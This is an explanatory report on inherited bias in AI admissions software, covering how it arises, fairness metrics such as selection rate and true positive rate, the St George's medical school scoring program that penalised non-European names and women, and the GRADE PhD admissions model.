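# Inherited bias in AI used for university admissions: where it comes from, how it is measured and what reduces it

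## How AI is used in admissions and how past bias gets into it

Universities use software at many points between a student's first enquiry and the offer of a place. Some programs estimate an applicant's chance of admission or graduation, some read essays and transcripts, and some answer questions in a chat window. Programs that score, rank or summarise applicants for the people who make the decision are called decision-support tools. Nearly all of this software learns patterns from older material, either a university's own past files or very large amounts of text from the web. If that material treats groups of people differently, the software can learn to do the same. A systematic difference in treatment that a system takes over from its training data is called inherited bias.

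These groups usually share a protected characteristic, a trait such as race or sex for which the law restricts different treatment. Researchers also study socioeconomic status, using measures such as income and parental education, and first-generation applicants, whose parents do not have a university degree. Documented cases go back to 1979, when a London medical school began developing a program for its first round of selection. Some systems have marked disadvantaged applicants down, while others have favoured them.

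### Three kinds of system

The oldest kind of AI used in admissions is a statistical model that predicts an outcome. A developer chooses the outcome, called the label, and fits the model to past applicants' records to find which combinations of grades, courses and activities go with it. *Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests* (Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims, 2023) used 13,248 applications to one selective US institution, with "admitted" as the label. Each application was turned into 1,434 columns of data, from intended major to the words in lists of hobbies and honours. The model produces a probability of admission for each new applicant, and the paper proposes sorting applicants by that probability into ten pools to help staff organise their reading.

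Student Select sold a commercial version of the idea. Soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, its chief technology officer, Will Rose, told Higher Ed Dive, a trade news site, that the company started with a university's selection rubric and historical admissions data. He said it then sorted applicants into three tiers by their likelihood of admission. Officers could approve the top tier faster, while staff still reviewed everyone else. The software also searched essays and recorded interviews for personality traits, so the word "flexibility" in reply to a particular question might count as a sign of "openness to experience". About a dozen universities had contracts. Rose told Government Technology, another trade outlet, that the product was not meant to make admissions decisions. A person did sign off each decision, but placing applicants in a tier for faster approval goes some way towards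 admitting them.

Many more colleges use models that predict who will enrol, which helps them plan class sizes and set financial aid. RNL's *2025 Marketing and Recruitment Practices for Undergraduate Students* (2025), a consultancy's survey of 114 US institutions, reported that 80% of private and 62% of public four-year colleges used such models in 2024. But *Policy and Practice in U.S. College Admissions* (Bloem, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey for the College Board, which runs the SAT, found that only 13% of colleges reported using AI for statistical enrolment analytics. The wording probably explains most of the gap, because many offices would not call an ordinary regression "AI". When RNL asked about AI in enrolment operations, the corresponding shares were 14% and 16%. Vendors now sell predictive models as part of larger packages; Liaison (2026) announced a predictive scoring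 tool for its admissions platform in March 2026.

Software that reads applications is newer. Much of it uses large language models (LLMs), the systems behind current chatbots, which developers train on very large amounts of text to produce and assess text. An LLM can grade an essay from written instructions alone, without having seen any of the university's past decisions. Other essay-reading software is trained on a university's own material. Gecker (2025) reported in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it* that Virginia Tech spent three years developing an essay reader and trained it on past applicants' essays and the scoring rubric. From autumn 2025 the software replaced one of the two people who scored each essay, and a second person steps in if the human and machine scores differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale. The university had received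 57,622 applications for 7,000 places the year before. Stony Brook University was testing summaries of essays and recommendation letters, and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill faced complaints after its student newspaper reported that software was assessing the grammar and style of applicants' essays.

AI also does more routine work in admissions, such as processing transcripts. Sia, made by the company OneOrigin, extracts courses and credits from college transcripts and passes them to a university's records system. OneOrigin had 35 university clients when its chief executive spoke to Higher Ed Dive. He said the company would never let an AI make admissions decisions, but also that "Sia gives clues on whether to proceed with the applicant or not". OneOrigin's current transcript product is *Airr 3.0*. UC San Diego runs a system that matches about 60,000 incoming transcripts a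 year to student records and sends doubtful matches to staff. It made five errors in a check of more than 3,700 records. Bias has less room in matching transcripts than in judging essays, but it can still enter through names. In 2015, for example, Facebook's check for genuine names removed American Indian users from the platform. Five errors are too few to show whether UC San Diego's system fails more often on unusual names.

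Very few universities used AI to assess applicants in the 2024–25 admissions cycle. In a survey sent out in July 2025, Bloem and colleagues found that 5% of colleges used it to sort and process applicants or materials for review, 3% to analyse written material and 1% to score it. Between 16% and 19% were considering analysis or scoring. The survey reached about 2,800 institutions and drew 345 respondents, so the figures are approximate, and they predate Virginia Tech's reader. A February 2025 survey of graduate admissions staff asked a broader question. Gooch and Haviland (2026), in *The Algorithm at the Gate*, found that 32% used AI tools in their jobs at least weekly, which would include drafting emails. Seventy-one per cent of the staff did not expect AI to make admissions fairer within two to four years. Use in 2026 is less clear. In September 2026 the House Committee on Education and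 Workforce asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, to find out how widespread these uses are, noting reports that some schools use AI for final decisions or are considering it.

Chatbots that answer applicants' questions are much more common than software that assesses applications. A third of the colleges that Bloem and colleagues surveyed ran one, rising to 58% of smaller public colleges, though RNL's figures for the previous year were between 20% and 32%. Applicants also use general chatbots such as ChatGPT. EAB's *Nearly Half of High School Students Now Use AI in College Search* (2026), a consultancy's survey of more than 5,000 US teenagers, found that 46% did so, up from 26% in spring 2025. In the UK, *The Role of AI in Student Decision Making* (2026), from the national admissions service UCAS, put the figure at 48% among applicants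 and first-year students who used AI at all. Only 10% of the AI users in the UCAS survey trusted it with important decisions, and 8% of those who had used it to explore higher education said that a negative answer would probably make them drop a university from their list. In the US survey, 18% of the teenagers had already dropped a college because of something in AI-generated search results. The questions differ too much for a direct comparison, but people may well underrate how much a chatbot influences them. Bias at this stage affects people before they apply, so a university cannot detect it from its own records.

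### How past bias gets in

Past bias enters a model most directly through its labels, the outcomes it is trained to predict. A model trained to predict who was admitted learns to copy earlier selectors' decisions, including the wrong ones. Suppose selectors admitted 30 of every 100 applicants from one group and 20 of every 100 equally able applicants from another. The model that best predicts their decisions will reproduce that gap, and a model that closed it would look less accurate, because accuracy is measured against those decisions. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, told Higher Ed Dive that such systems also lend legitimacy to the old inequality. The way outcomes are grouped can also distort labels. Lee and colleagues counted wait-listed and withdrawn applicants as "denied", a reasonable simplification, but one that treats an applicant who withdrew after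 a better offer elsewhere as rejected. If one group withdraws more often, the model will learn to rate its members lower.

A developer can avoid the selectors' prejudices by predicting success at university instead, but measures of success such as grades and on-time graduation also reflect who had to take a job during term. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) uses SAT scores to distinguish two problems. Historical bias occurs when past disadvantage has held back the skills that the test measures, and measurement bias occurs when the skills are equal but the test measures them inaccurately. Both can affect the outcome as well as the inputs, but a better test would fix only measurement bias.

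Deleting race or sex from the data, many people's first remedy, tends to fail because of proxies, which are permitted information that stands in for a protected characteristic. In *College Admissions* (2025), a review of the US research, Klasik notes that essays, recommendation letters and preferences for the children of alumni are all linked to family background, and that test scores correlate strongly with family income. Lee and colleagues removed names, addresses and the names of high schools from their data, which still held the type of school, the languages an applicant spoke and whether the applicant had a fee waiver. In the SAT experiments of *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, withholding an applicant's group did not solve the problem of a mismeasured score, but models given the group could correct for it with a slight loss of accuracy.

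Klasik points out that school and neighbourhood are imperfect proxies for race, which is why policies that rely on them produce less racial diversity than direct consideration of race did. A proxy can therefore pass on part of an old penalty even if it is too weak to undo that penalty reliably.

An algorithm can also grade pupils partly on their school's past results. In 2020, after the pandemic cancelled A-level exams in England, the exam regulator calculated grades with a model that relied on each school's past results, and university places depended on those grades. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophical paper named after the chant of protesting students, argues that it is reasonable to adjust teachers' predictions by a school's record if staff and marking habits stay stable. It objects to making individual grades follow the school's historical pattern in such detail. An outstanding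 pupil at a school with no history of top grades could hardly get one.

Models can also perform worse for groups that are rare in their training data, even if no one involved was prejudiced. *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* (2026) cites a 2022 review by Baker and Hawn, who found that educational algorithms perform unequally across race, gender, nationality and disability. A common cause is that developers train on whatever data are easy to get, and the models then perform worst for the groups least represented in those data. Lee and colleagues, for example, trained on about 10,600 applications, 11.5% of them successful. A group making up 1% of those applications would have about 106 members and some 12 admissions, which is very little data for learning what a promising applicant from that group looks like. The researchers also merged some categories that fell below 1% into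 a single value, "RARE". This is standard practice, but it can make small groups with nothing in common indistinguishable to the model.

A university knows how its own students fared, but, as Stoyanovich put it, "We don't know how somebody would have done who you didn't admit." A model that predicts success from those students' records can therefore overrate or underrate applicants. If a college has admitted only exceptional applicants from rural schools, its records will show rural students thriving, and the model may overrate an ordinary rural applicant. If it has admitted none, the model has to extrapolate from students who resemble rural applicants in other ways. Once the college acts on the model's predictions, the students it admits become the next round of training data, which can entrench early mistakes. *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* describes a similar effect after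 enrolment, where labelling a student "at risk" reduces the support they receive and so helps cause the predicted failure.

LLMs can also bring in bias from outside the university's own files. They learn which words tend to occur together in a very large body of text, and that text links names, places, dialects and schools with wealth, ability and suitable careers. A model can draw on those links when it judges a personal statement or answers an applicant's question. A teenager gave UCAS a typical example: "Based on everything you know about me, where should I apply for university?" Developers then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers, which brings in the raters' preferences. Researchers can check old admissions files for gaps between groups, but web text has no equivalent record, so they mostly study this source of bias by examining what the model produces.

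### How to measure it

Most work on fairness in education compares groups, according to *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets* (2025). An invented example shows how the common comparisons work. Group A has 600 applicants and group B has 400, and a model recommends 180 from A and 60 from B. In this example, 300 applicants in A and 160 in B would succeed if admitted, though no real admissions office has these figures. The model recommends 150 of the 300 and 48 of the 160.

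| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | recommended ÷ all applicants | 180/600 = 30% | 60/400 = 15% |
| True positive rate | recommended who would succeed ÷ all who would succeed | 150/300 = 50% | 48/160 = 30% |
| False positive rate | recommended who would not succeed ÷ all who would not succeed | 30/300 = 10% | 12/240 = 5% |
| Predictive value | recommended who would succeed ÷ all recommended | 150/180 = 83% | 48/60 = 80% |

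The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the other's. Here it is 0.5, so members of B get a recommendation half as often as members of A. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Equal selection rates would satisfy "demographic parity". Among applicants who would do well, the true positive rate is the share who get a recommendation. It is half in A and less than a third in B, a large gap that violates "equal opportunity". "Equalized odds" also requires equal false positive rates. Predictive value is similar in the two groups. Of the people the model recommends, 83% in A and 80% in B would succeed, and with only 60 recommendations in B the difference could easily be chance. A university that checked only how its recommended students did would see no problem, even though 112 capable applicants in B got no recommendation.

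This disagreement is arithmetic, and better programming would not remove it. For any group,

selection rate = share who would succeed × true positive rate ÷ predictive value.

The selection rate is the share of applicants who would succeed times the true positive rate, divided by the predictive value. That gives 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.83, or 30%, in A and 0.4 × 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or 15%, in B. As long as the share who would succeed differs between groups (50% and 40% here), the selection rate, true positive rate and predictive value cannot all be equal across them, so someone has to choose which should be. Suppose the university insists on a selection rate of 30% for B, which means 120 recommendations. If 80% of those people would succeed, the recommendations include 96 of the 160 capable applicants in B, a true positive rate of 60%, compared with 50% in A. If the university instead holds B's true positive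 rate at 50%, only 80 of the 120 would succeed, and the predictive value drops to 67%.

Other measures start from a single applicant. A paired audit changes one trait, such as a first name, in an otherwise identical application or question and compares the answers. It is cheap, suits LLMs well, and doesn't require knowing which applicants would succeed. However, it can miss bias that works through proxies for the trait. If an auditor changes "female" to "male" but leaves in the captaincy of the girls' hockey team, the audit tests only the effect of that word. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) lists causal fairness beside statistical and similarity-based fairness. Causal fairness concerns whether the prediction would change if the trait itself had been different. Assessing this takes a model of everything the trait influences, and such models are open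 to dispute. Similarity-based or individual fairness requires that similar applicants be treated similarly, so it depends on how someone defines "similar".

Studies of past decisions often report an odds ratio, which is the odds of admission with a trait divided by the odds without it, other things held equal. In the invented example, the odds of a recommendation are 180 to 420 in A and 60 to 340 in B, a ratio of about 2.4 before any adjustment for grades or courses. Education researchers also use a measure called ABROCA. For each group, a curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every cut-off that could turn a model's scores into recommendations. ABROCA is the area between the two groups' curves, so it does not depend on the cut-off a particular university chooses.

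Real admissions data rarely allow anyone to compute a model's true positive rate or predictive value, because both depend on which applicants would succeed. At the institution that Lee and colleagues studied, about 88% of applicants did not get in, so there is no record of how they would have done there. Results are also missing for admitted students who chose another university. The predictive value requires outcomes for everyone the model recommended, including those the university rejected, and the true positive rate also requires them for everyone the model passed over. Researchers commonly get round this by replacing "would succeed" with "was admitted", which changes what the figures mean. A true positive rate of 50% then means that the model picked out half of the people the selectors chose. If the selectors were unfair, a model with a perfect score reproduces their unfair decisions.

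### What people mean by "bias"

People who argue about admissions software often agree on the numbers but disagree about what counts as bias. Some define it as unequal treatment, meaning that a process is biased if changing only the race or sex on an applicant's file would change the decision. This definition is the easiest for an applicant to base a complaint on, and it requires no theory of why groups differ. Critics reply that if a test score is misleading, using it the same way for everyone carries its error into the decisions. If the invented model above never received applicants' group, it would meet this standard despite its impact ratio of 0.5.

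Others judge fairness by results. Fairness research commonly assumes, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* states explicitly, that without bias, skills would be spread evenly across groups. On that assumption, a large gap in selection rates is evidence of bias at some stage, and a university that ignores the gap helps to preserve it. The harm may have happened in primary school, in which case a model that accurately measures its effects is not the source. People who judge by results can accept that and still say that the university should not compound the harm.

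A third camp defines bias as choosing a weaker applicant over a stronger one for an irrelevant reason. The true positive rate and the predictive value fit this view, which has the advantage of counting both favouritism and prejudice as bias. But it requires a definition of merit. Klasik reports that students selected on academic factors alone go on to earn less than those admitted under holistic review, which judges the whole application in context. Future earnings are also a contested definition of merit. Benjamin Lira Luttges, who was researching AI in admissions at the University of Pennsylvania, told Higher Ed Dive that it is not clear what society wants admissions to maximise, and that careless design could decide this by accident.

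In the last and narrowest sense, which is in some ways the most practical, a tool is biased if it departs from the university's own policy. In the survey by Bloem and colleagues, 88% of colleges used holistic review for at least some applicants, and 89% of the highly selective ones gave weight to information about an applicant's background. If a college gives extra credit for a B earned at a struggling school, a model that omits the credit is biased in this sense, however evenly it treats the grades. This definition leaves the choice of aims to people who can be held accountable for them, but it takes the policy as given. A tool that faithfully applied a preference for the children of alumni would count as unbiased, even though Klasik's review links that preference to family background.

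Whichever definition of bias a university adopts, it can try to reduce that bias by changing the training data, the training procedure, the finished scores or how staff use them. Reweighing, for example, adjusts the weight of each past case before training begins. The law limits corrections that take an applicant's race into account.

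## St George's Hospital Medical School: a program that copied its selectors

In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London received about 2,000 applications a year for 150 places. According to *A blot on the profession*, a British Medical Journal editorial (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), staff interviewed about a quarter of the applicants and offered places to roughly 70% of those they met. Nearly all the rejections therefore came before the interview, when staff read the written forms.

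Geoffrey Franglen, the school's vice-dean and one of the readers, began writing a program in the 1970s to take over this first round. According to *Untold History of AI*, an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, he mainly wanted to save time, but he also hoped that scoring every form by the same calculation would remove the inconsistencies between readers.

Franglen set the program's weights by hand. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) quotes the official report, which says he watched the selectors' decisions over several years and adjusted the program to match. A modern developer would use machine learning to find the weights, but in both cases the program is built to reproduce the selectors' own decisions. In 1979 the school put that year's applicants through both the program and the human panel, and the results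 matched 90–95% of the time. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

### How the score worked

The national application form had no question about race. The program used surname and place of birth to class each applicant as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian", and being classed as non-Caucasian worsened the score. IEEE Spectrum reports penalties of 15 points for a non-European name and, on average, three points for being a woman.

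Joe Collier, then a senior lecturer at the school, saw both penalties applied and described them on his blog more than thirty years later. In November 1986 he walked past an office where an administrator, William Evans, was entering applications, and noticed that the screen asked for each applicant's sex and ethnicity. He asked Evans to enter a half-finished application as male and Caucasian, which gave a score of 19. When Evans entered the same applicant as female and non-Caucasian, the score was 37. Lower scores were better, and Evans told him that the first version would get an interview and the second a rejection. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the two penalties IEEE Spectrum reports, although the magazine describes points being subtracted and Collier saw them added.

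Collier had in effect run a paired audit, except that he changed two traits at once instead of the usual one. Evans told him that ethnicity counted for much more than sex, which fits the 15 points for ethnicity and three for sex.

As many as 60 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin, according to Lowry and Macpherson. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995), an article in Times Higher Education, gives the same number but counts only non-Caucasian applicants. Sixty is 3% of 2,000 applicants, but it equals about 12% of the roughly 500 interviews the school held each year. Collier says the program ran for four years, which would put the total at up to 240 people.

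In this case, Lowry and Macpherson rejected the possible excuse that some doctors from overseas lacked the English to practise, because everyone the program scored had applied on the ordinary UK form and would have had a good command of the language.

### Seven years without a complaint from outside

People inside the school had several chances to stop the program. Collier writes that a senior committee reviewed it before the school formally adopted it and saw nothing wrong. In 1984 Evans raised the discrimination with his line manager. According to an internal memo, the manager told him that such "matters should be kept confidential". The manager specifically did not want Collier to hear of it. IEEE Spectrum reports that staff who later reviewed the program noticed the rules on name and birthplace, but Franglen assured them that the rules came from past admissions data and would make only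 a marginal difference. When Collier asked the dean how the school chose its students, the dean told him he would not understand the program.

St George's later said it had no idea that the program contained a racial element. That was probably true of many staff, but it is hard to believe of the whole institution, since whoever typed in an application had to answer a question about ethnicity.

Collier took what he had seen to Aggrey Burke, a colleague with whom he had worked on race for years, and they wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, which had powers under the Race Relations Act 1976. Lowry and Macpherson date the complaint to December 1986. Collier says that colleagues then ostracised him and told him he had forfeited any chance of a professorship. (He did become a professor some years later, and eventually received a public apology.)

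The Commission's report, published on 25 February 1988, concluded that the school had discriminated illegally. The Commission could have served a formal notice ordering the school to stop, but decided against it. According to Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament, a minister told MPs four days after publication that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its procedures. St George's scrapped the program, tried to trace people it might have harmed and offered places to three applicants it had previously turned down. That is very few out of a possible 240, though by 1988 many of the others would have been well into degrees elsewhere.

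The Commission recommended that staff who use a program in selection find out what it contains. Many at St George's had not done so, and those who had did not report what they found. It also recommended that everyone involved in selection be trained on discrimination, and that no one person be solely responsible for any stage. It wanted the national form to ask about racial origin so that schools could compare their applicants with the people they accepted. Lowry and Macpherson found it ironic that protecting minorities should require identifying them. The admissions service began collecting this information in autumn 1989.

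### What 90–95% agreement was worth

The 1979 trial convinced the school's administrators that a program could replace the readers, but its 90–95% figure is ambiguous. Lowry and Macpherson call it a correlation with the panel's gradings, while IEEE Spectrum says the program agreed with the panel that often. Two sets of scores can correlate at 0.9 and still put many applicants on opposite sides of a cut-off. If the figure does mean matching decisions, it needs to be compared with a baseline. Staff rejected three-quarters of applicants from their paper applications, so a program that rejected everybody would have agreed with them 75% of the time.

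More seriously, a fairer program would have scored worse in the trial. Suppose the penalties denied 60 applicants an interview and gave their slots to 60 others, and the panel would have made the same choices. Removing the penalties would change 120 of 2,000 decisions, or 6%, so a program that had matched the panel 95% of the time would drop to 89%. The developers of GRADE, a later program for PhD admissions in Texas, also modelled it on a committee's past decisions.

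Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program introduced no new bias, and the Commission wrote that it "replicated the discrimination that was already being practised by the selectors". They are surely right that the bias came from the selectors, but it is less certain that the program discriminated by the same amount. The 15-point penalty applied to a minority of applicants, so Franglen could have set it too high and still matched the panel closely overall.

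Franglen wanted consistency, and the program also made the bias consistent. Before 1982, an applicant with a non-European name might have had a reader who paid no attention to names. Afterwards, the program applied the same deduction to everyone with such a name, based on decisions from the 1970s, regardless of what staff in 1986 would have decided.

However, the program left evidence. IEEE Spectrum argues that discrimination was rife in British universities and that St George's was caught only because it had written its biases into a program. Collier needed only one screen and two entries to show the bias, whereas proving that a human panel marks people down for their names takes years of data and statistical analysis. Bias in newer systems may be harder to detect, because a model that works through proxies has no line containing "non-Caucasian".

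### A diverse intake

St George's had a better record than most medical schools in London. Twelve per cent of its students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School. Collier and Burke had recently published an article accusing several other London schools of racist and sexist selection. Lowry and Macpherson found the comparison more worrying than reassuring, because it raised the question of what the other schools were doing.

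Intake figures like these are weak evidence about selection, because they also depend on who applies. For example, two hypothetical schools might each have 1,000 equally able applicants. The first has 300 minority applicants and accepts 10% of them and 20% of everyone else, so 30 of its 170 new students, or 18%, are from minorities. The second has 50 minority applicants and accepts 20% of every group, so its intake is 5% minority. The first school's minority share is more than three times as high, even though it accepts minority applicants at half the rate of others, an impact ratio of 0.5.

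It is still difficult to find the right comparison for St George's. Nationally, people with non-European surnames made up 11.2% of medical applicants in 1981 and 22.9% in 1986. An intake of 12% looks proportionate compared with the first figure, but about half of what one would expect compared with the second. The school's 1986 students had applied over several years between those dates, and the national applicant pool may not have resembled the school's own.

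Younge offers a more specific explanation. Thirty-seven per cent of non-Caucasian entrants to St George's came through clearing, the August process that fills leftover places once exam results are out, compared with 11% of Caucasian entrants. These entrants had been rejected earlier and were admitted after getting their grades, so a school could mark down non-Caucasian applicants at the first stage and still enrol many of them. The figures do not show how many applicants rejected by the program got in later, because other schools may have turned down some of those who came through clearing.

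The minister who answered in Parliament in 1988 made a similar inference about women. He said he saw no evidence of general discrimination and pointed out that women made up almost half of enrolments in higher education. He may have been right about medicine, where studies of applicants in 1981 and 1986 found no disadvantage for women. But women's share of enrolments could not establish that there was no general discrimination, and the Commission had just found sex discrimination at one school.

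### The applicants of 1990

To detect discrimination by a human panel, researchers need the qualifications of both the applicants it rejected and the applicants it accepted. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* (McManus, Richards and colleagues, 1995) uses this data on 6,901 people who applied in 1990 to study medicine. All had applied to at least one of five participating schools, but most had also applied to several others, so the researchers could examine selection at all 28 UK medical schools. They analysed the 5,553 British nationals, 47% of whom got a place.

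They tested 30 characteristics, from exam grades to the date of application, and found that eight, including ethnic origin, independently predicted acceptance. With the other seven held equal, white applicants had odds of acceptance 1.46 times those of applicants from ethnic minorities. *Skewed selection needs rethink* (McManus and Richards, 1995), written for general readers, described minority applicants as 46% less likely to get in, which overstates the gap. If a white applicant had a 50% chance of a place, a comparable minority applicant would have a chance of about 41%. The odds ratio in the 1986 study was 2.7, so the disadvantage had probably shrunk, though the two studies did not use identical measures.

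The researchers then asked what selectors were reacting to. Two people independently coded whether each surname was European, and the analysis compared the effect of surname with those of ethnic origin, birthplace, parents' and grandparents' birthplaces and the age at which the applicant learned English. Of these, only surname mattered. A non-European surname lowered the odds of acceptance by a factor of 1.68, and once the analysis included surname, being non-white made no difference (an odds ratio of 0.99). McManus and colleagues reasoned that because a surname has no bearing on aptitude, selectors must have been using it to identify applicants' ethnic origin and discriminate on that basis. Franglen's program had used surnames in the same way.

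The result depends heavily on applicants whose surname did not suggest their ethnic origin, such as black applicants with European surnames. Only 3% of all applicants were black, so the estimate for ethnic origin is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.33. A modest disadvantage unrelated to names could have gone undetected.

A non-European surname was a statistically significant handicap at 12 of the 28 schools, and the effect was in the same direction at 15 of the other 16. Non-white applicants were disadvantaged mainly at the offer stage. The same predicted A-level grades were less likely to bring them an offer, although teachers' predictions were equally accurate for white and non-white applicants. Non-white applicants also did worse at equal grades after the results came out, presumably in clearing. Nationally, this late route, through which many had entered St George's,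 did not make up for the earlier losses.

McManus and Richards proposed that the admissions service withhold names until the interview stage. Leeds tried something close to this for 1998 entry, and *Difficulties with anonymous shortlisting of medical school applications* (Lumb and Vail, 2000) reported the results. A clerk deleted names, countries of birth and other identifying text from the forms. Two tutors scored each of 2,047 applications, one using the full version and the other the anonymous one. Applicants with non-European names scored 1.5 to 2 points lower out of 40, enough for many of them to miss out on an offer or interview. Hiding the names made no difference to their scores.

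This counts against the surname explanation, at least for Leeds in the late 1990s. The tutors knew about the trial, though, and may have marked the full forms more fairly than usual. The anonymous forms also did not fully hide ethnicity. One tutor still identified nearly half of the minority applicants, mostly from personal statements about cultural activities and from exam passes in Asian languages. Lumb and Vail pointed out that deleting those details too would have removed activities and qualifications that could earn applicants marks.

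## GRADE: predicting a PhD admissions committee in Texas

Thirty years after St George's began using a program for its first round of selection, the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin had the same shortage of readers' time. Applications to its PhD program rose from about 200 a year in the early 1990s to nearly three times that by 2012. At least two faculty members read every file, and doubtful applicants got up to five readers, each of whom spent 10 to 30 minutes on the file. To reduce this work, Austin Waters, a graduate student, and Risto Miikkulainen, a professor, built GRADE (Graduate Admissions Evaluator). The program, described in *GRADE* (2013), predicted how likely the committee was to admit each applicant, so that faculty could concentrate on the uncertain cases.

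### What the model learned from

GRADE learned from 1,467 applications made between 2009 and 2012. The label was the committee's decision to admit or reject the applicant. GRADE turned each application into 427 numbers, most of them ones and zeros.

GRADE converted grades and test scores to percentile ranks, then recorded which cut-offs each rank passed. An undergraduate grade average at the 42nd percentile passed the cut-offs at 20 and 40 but missed those at 60 and 80. These cut-offs let the model treat a score as good enough once it passed a certain level. A higher mark on the quantitative part of the GRE, a standard US test for graduate applicants, improved an applicant's chances, but each step up added less. Other features combined facts about an applicant, such as their grades and the standing of their college.

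The program combined all of an applicant's recommendation letters, ignored word order and compressed the word counts into 50 numbers using latent semantic analysis, which groups words that tend to appear in the same documents. The words "best", "award" and "research" were associated with admission, and "good", "class" and "programming" with rejection. Waters and Miikkulainen attribute the link with rejection partly to the faculty's preference for research potential over technical skill. They tried the same method on statements of purpose but dropped it because it did not improve the predictions. They also left out publications, awards, the subject of the first degree and the reputation of the letter writers, because they had no reliable way to extract this information.

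The model was a logistic regression. It multiplies each of the 427 numbers by a weight, adds the results into a sum *s*, and converts *s* into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). Training looks for the weights that best fit the past decisions, with a penalty equal to a constant, λ, times the total size of the weights. The penalty pushes a weight to exactly zero if its feature adds little to the fit. Only 58 of the 427 features kept a weight, so people could read through those 58 and check that they made sense. This is why Waters and Miikkulainen preferred the method to a support vector machine, which predicted nearly as well but used almost every feature.

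An undergraduate average of B+ or lower made admission very unlikely, and so did a quantitative GRE score below the 80th percentile. A high verbal score helped only applicants who also had a high quantitative score. Applicants who wanted to study machine learning, artificial intelligence or robotics had lower chances, because the department had many good applicants in those areas. The past record of the applicant's last college had one of the heaviest weights.

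### A college's past record as a feature

The applicants of those four years had attended 714 colleges and universities, an average of only about two applications each. A separate yes/no feature for every college would have given the model almost nothing to learn from. GRADE instead replaced the college's name with a single number summarising how its earlier applicants had fared. Mougan, Alvarez and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Implications of Encoding Protected Categorical Attributes*, describe this technique, called target encoding, as standard practice for categorical variables with many possible values. They also point out that the estimate varies widely when a category has few cases. For a college with one past applicant, an unadjusted figure repeats that applicant's result.

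Waters and Miikkulainen adjusted for this by starting every college from the same prior estimate and letting real decisions pull it up or down. The feature is

ψ(α + number admitted) − ψ(β + number rejected),

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers but falls away steeply near zero. The result is the college's average log odds of admission. A value of 0 corresponds to an even chance, and lower values to worse ones. Waters and Miikkulainen chose α and β so that the starting estimate matched the admission rate among colleges with two or fewer applicants, but did not publish the two numbers. The table uses invented ones, α = 0.5 and β = 4.5, which amount to a starting rate of 10% with the weight of five imaginary applicants.

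| College's past record | Estimated admission rate | Value of the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 12 admitted of 30 | 36% | −0.61 |
| 1 admitted of 6 | 14% | −2.16 |
| no past applicants | 10% | −3.35 |
| 0 admitted of 2 | 7% | −3.76 |
| 0 admitted of 6 | 5% | −4.27 |

The first and last colleges in the table differ by 3.66 on this feature. The paper doesn't give the model's weight on the feature, but if it were 0.5, that gap would divide an applicant's odds of admission by about six. If an applicant from the first college had a predicted 40% chance of admission, one from the last college with the same grades, test scores and letters would have about a 10% chance. The second applicant would have a better chance coming from a college that had never sent the department anyone.

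Six rejections are weak evidence against a college. The department admitted 15.6% of its applicants in 2013, so if a college's applicants were as strong as the average, all six would be rejected more than a third of the time (0.844⁶ ≈ 0.36). One admission among the six would have moved the feature from −4.27 to −2.16. Mougan and colleagues call the error that comes from small groups "reducible" because more data shrinks it, and in their experiments smoothing of the kind GRADE used removed much of the resulting unfairness with little loss of accuracy. But they distinguish this error from bias that remains however much data there is. If the committee had habitually underrated a college, a longer record would only make the low figure look more reliable.

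GRADE had a second measure of colleges. Waters and Miikkulainen surveyed faculty who knew universities in different parts of the world and made lists of "elite" and "good" institutions. Every other college counted as "other". Applicants with very high grades from elite universities got an extra boost, which the applicant above could not get however high their grades were.

It is reasonable to take the applicant's college into account, because grading standards vary and human readers consider where a grade comes from. Waters and Miikkulainen argued that a program with no outside knowledge of universities needs some substitute for it. However, the substitute in GRADE records what the committee thought of a college's applicants, whereas a feature based on how the college's graduates did in the PhD would measure something about the college itself.

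### Sorting 588 applicants

In 2013 GRADE scored the 588 new applicants. It converted each probability into a score from 0 to 5, the scale human readers used, based on the applicant's rank among all past and current applicants. Applicants in the middle of the pool received 3.5, and roughly the top 3% received 4.5. GRADE also listed each applicant's two strongest and two weakest attributes, which it found by replacing each attribute in turn with other applicants' values and measuring how much the probability changed.

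The department treated the 27 applicants who scored above 4.4 as likely admits, the 148 who scored between 3.83 and 4.4 as possible admits, and the remaining 413 (70%) as likely rejects. Only the middle group was certain to get a full reading. For the other two groups, each of the nine committee members only checked GRADE's score, on about three top files and 46 bottom ones. The committee then ranked everybody by human score, or by GRADE's if there was none, and gave 103 files near the cut-off a second round of reading before a final meeting. GRADE's score determined how much attention an applicant got, as did the tiers that Student Select sold to universities a decade later.

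GRADE predicted the committee's decision correctly for 87.1% of applicants. Waters and Miikkulainen noted that this means little, because rejecting everyone would have been right 84.4% of the time. On 588 files, the difference is about 16 decisions. Their paper reports 92 admissions and 546 rejections, but the second number must be 496, which fits both the total of 588 and the printed 84.4%. The program did better at the extremes. It made no mistakes in picking out about a tenth of the applicants the committee would admit, and almost none in picking out about half of those the committee would reject.

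Even these figures slightly overstate the model's accuracy. In 2013 the committee saw GRADE's scores and used them to rank any file that no human had scored, so the predictions influenced the decisions that Waters and Miikkulainen tested them against. The 2012 trial was a better test because readers did not see the scores. That year, the only saving came from skipping the second reading when GRADE predicted rejection and the first reader also favoured it, which cut reviews by 24%.

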